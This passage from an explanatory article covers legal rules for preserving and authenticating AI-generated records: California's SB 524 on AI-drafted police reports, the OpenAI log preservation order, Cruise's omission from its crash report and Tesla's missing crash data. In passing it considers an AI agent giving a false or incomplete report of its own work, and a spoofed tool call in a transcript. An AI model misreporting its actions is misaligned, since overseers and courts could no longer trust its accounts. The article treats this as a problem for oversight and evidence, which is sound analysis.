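California's SB 524 is narrower than these laws, but it directly protects an original record. Since January 2026, it has required any police force that uses AI to write a report to disclose this in the report and to keep the first AI-written draft for as long as it keeps the final version. The force must also keep an audit trail that identifies the officer who used the tool and any video or audio used to create the draft. The officer must sign the report to confirm that its facts are true.

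The law followed criticism of Draft One, an Axon tool that turns police body camera audio into draft reports. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that the tool did not save the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was by design, because keeping drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. The group also found that police forces had no simple way to list all the reports written with the tool, which made the reports hard to audit.

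There is more reason to keep an AI draft of a police report than a draft typed by hand, because either the AI or the officer could have written any given sentence. If a report states that a man reached for his waistband and the video doesn't show it, the court needs to know whether the officer added the sentence or merely failed to delete it. The final report doesn't show which, and the officer may not remember. The argument for discarding drafts is that nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type by hand, and that a defence lawyer could make an innocent correction look suspicious.

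Fox 13, a television station in Utah, reported that an AI tool that police in Heber City were testing wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a film was playing in the background. That error is easy to catch, but the reviewing officer is much more likely to miss a wrong street name or a remark attributed to the wrong person.

SB 524 would require police to keep the model's output and identify its source material, which is enough to find most discrepancies. It does not require them to keep the model's reasoning, instructions or version, so an investigator may be able to show that the tool invented a sentence but not find out why.

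### Machine records in court

In US federal courts, whoever presents a record must first authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. An engineer can describe how the system produced the log, or a qualified person can certify it in writing. A matching hash value can show that a copy is identical to the original. Authentication doesn't prove that the entries are true, so a genuine OpenAI transcript containing a spoofed tool call could still be authenticated.

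The rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, may not keep out an AI agent's false report of its own work, because the rule applies to statements by people. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a location marker placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay because no person had made the statement. The other side could still challenge the reliability of the agent's report.

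Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would address part of this problem. It covers machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A party offering such evidence without an expert would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, properly applied. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025, and the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

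The proposed rule would suit AI analysis of evidence better than ordinary logs. If a company offered an AI model's conclusion that 1,300 transcripts contained no serious tampering, the court could ask how many planted cases of tampering the model had missed. A server's command log is less like expert opinion, so the rule might not apply to it. The rule would also govern only what a jury may consider, and would not require anyone to keep the transcripts.

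A separate duty to keep evidence begins once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. It must then take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it loses records that cannot be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable, require proof that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A company whose routine 30-day deletion erased a transcript before anyone complained has usually done nothing wrong, so it matters that preservation letters are sent early. The Next Web counts 15 states that told OpenAI to preserve documents after the Hugging Face attack, but those letters could not recover anything OpenAI had already deleted.

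### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also make a company keep far too much. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order overrode this for most consumer accounts and many developers. ChatGPT Enterprise customers and developers with zero-retention agreements were exempt.

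The publishers reasonably argued that if users who got around paywalls were more likely to delete their chats, the surviving logs would understate the copying, and no later order could restore the deleted chats. But preserving the chats mainly burdened people outside the case. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about an illness or a divorce and then deleted the chat could no longer rely on OpenAI to erase it. District judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

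The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order. It had proposed producing a sample of 20 million conversations from the tens of billions in its logs, but later wanted to hand over only the conversations that a search had flagged as relevant. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

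The whole sample is better evidence than search results because a search finds only the forms of copying that someone thought to look for. Without the other conversations, the publishers also could not calculate how common copying was. But removing names does not fully protect users, because a long conversation about someone's job and family can identify them. The court relied partly on a protective order that restricts who can read the logs.

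The order against OpenAI required it to preserve "output log data", which suited a case about text shown to users but did not clearly cover hidden reasoning, tool results or the state of an outside database. After an agent incident, a better order would name each of these for the affected runs, add a random sample of ordinary runs for comparison, and set an end date. It would preserve more of the relevant evidence while keeping far fewer conversations from unrelated users.

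### What Cruise left out

Regulators of automated vehicles have dealt with incomplete accounts for longer. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

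Cruise had video and sensor data that showed the dragging, and its staff knew about it by the next morning. But the company's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, described the first impact and omitted the dragging. In video meetings with officials, Cruise's staff tried to play the full recording but did not point out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive them.

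California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company later agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution. These payments totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors. Losing the permits and regulators' trust was much more damaging, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

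NHTSA's reporting order helped by giving the regulator a written statement to compare with the evidence, but it did not automatically give NHTSA the video or sensor data. A report about an AI agent could fail in the same way, by describing events accurately but stopping when the most serious harm began. A rule could prevent this by requiring the company to submit the original recording with the report, or at least to preserve the recording and list every event from the start of the incident until the system stopped.

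### Missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had his foot on the accelerator and was reaching for his phone, which he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of data, including video and readings from its systems. The plaintiffs spent years trying to get this data, and Tesla maintained that it did not have it. The plaintiffs' forensic expert then examined a copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer and found traces showing that the upload had succeeded. Tesla located the package on its own servers. It denied deliberately hiding the data and called its handling of the matter clumsy.

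On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a defective design and a failure to warn. It set compensation at $129 million and assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla owed about $42.6 million of the compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages, or about $243 million in total. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue about what the car had detected before the crash, which they could not otherwise have shown in the same detail. The damages were not a penalty for the missing data, and nobody can say how much the missing data influenced the jury.

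The expert could prove without Tesla's server that the package existed, because the car held an independent trace of the transfer. Lawyers investigating an AI agent can look for similar traces, such as a deployer's record of encrypted reasoning blocks, a bill for reasoning tokens, or a receiving system's log of a request. They can then ask the provider for the record of a run at a specific time and test any claim that no such record exists.
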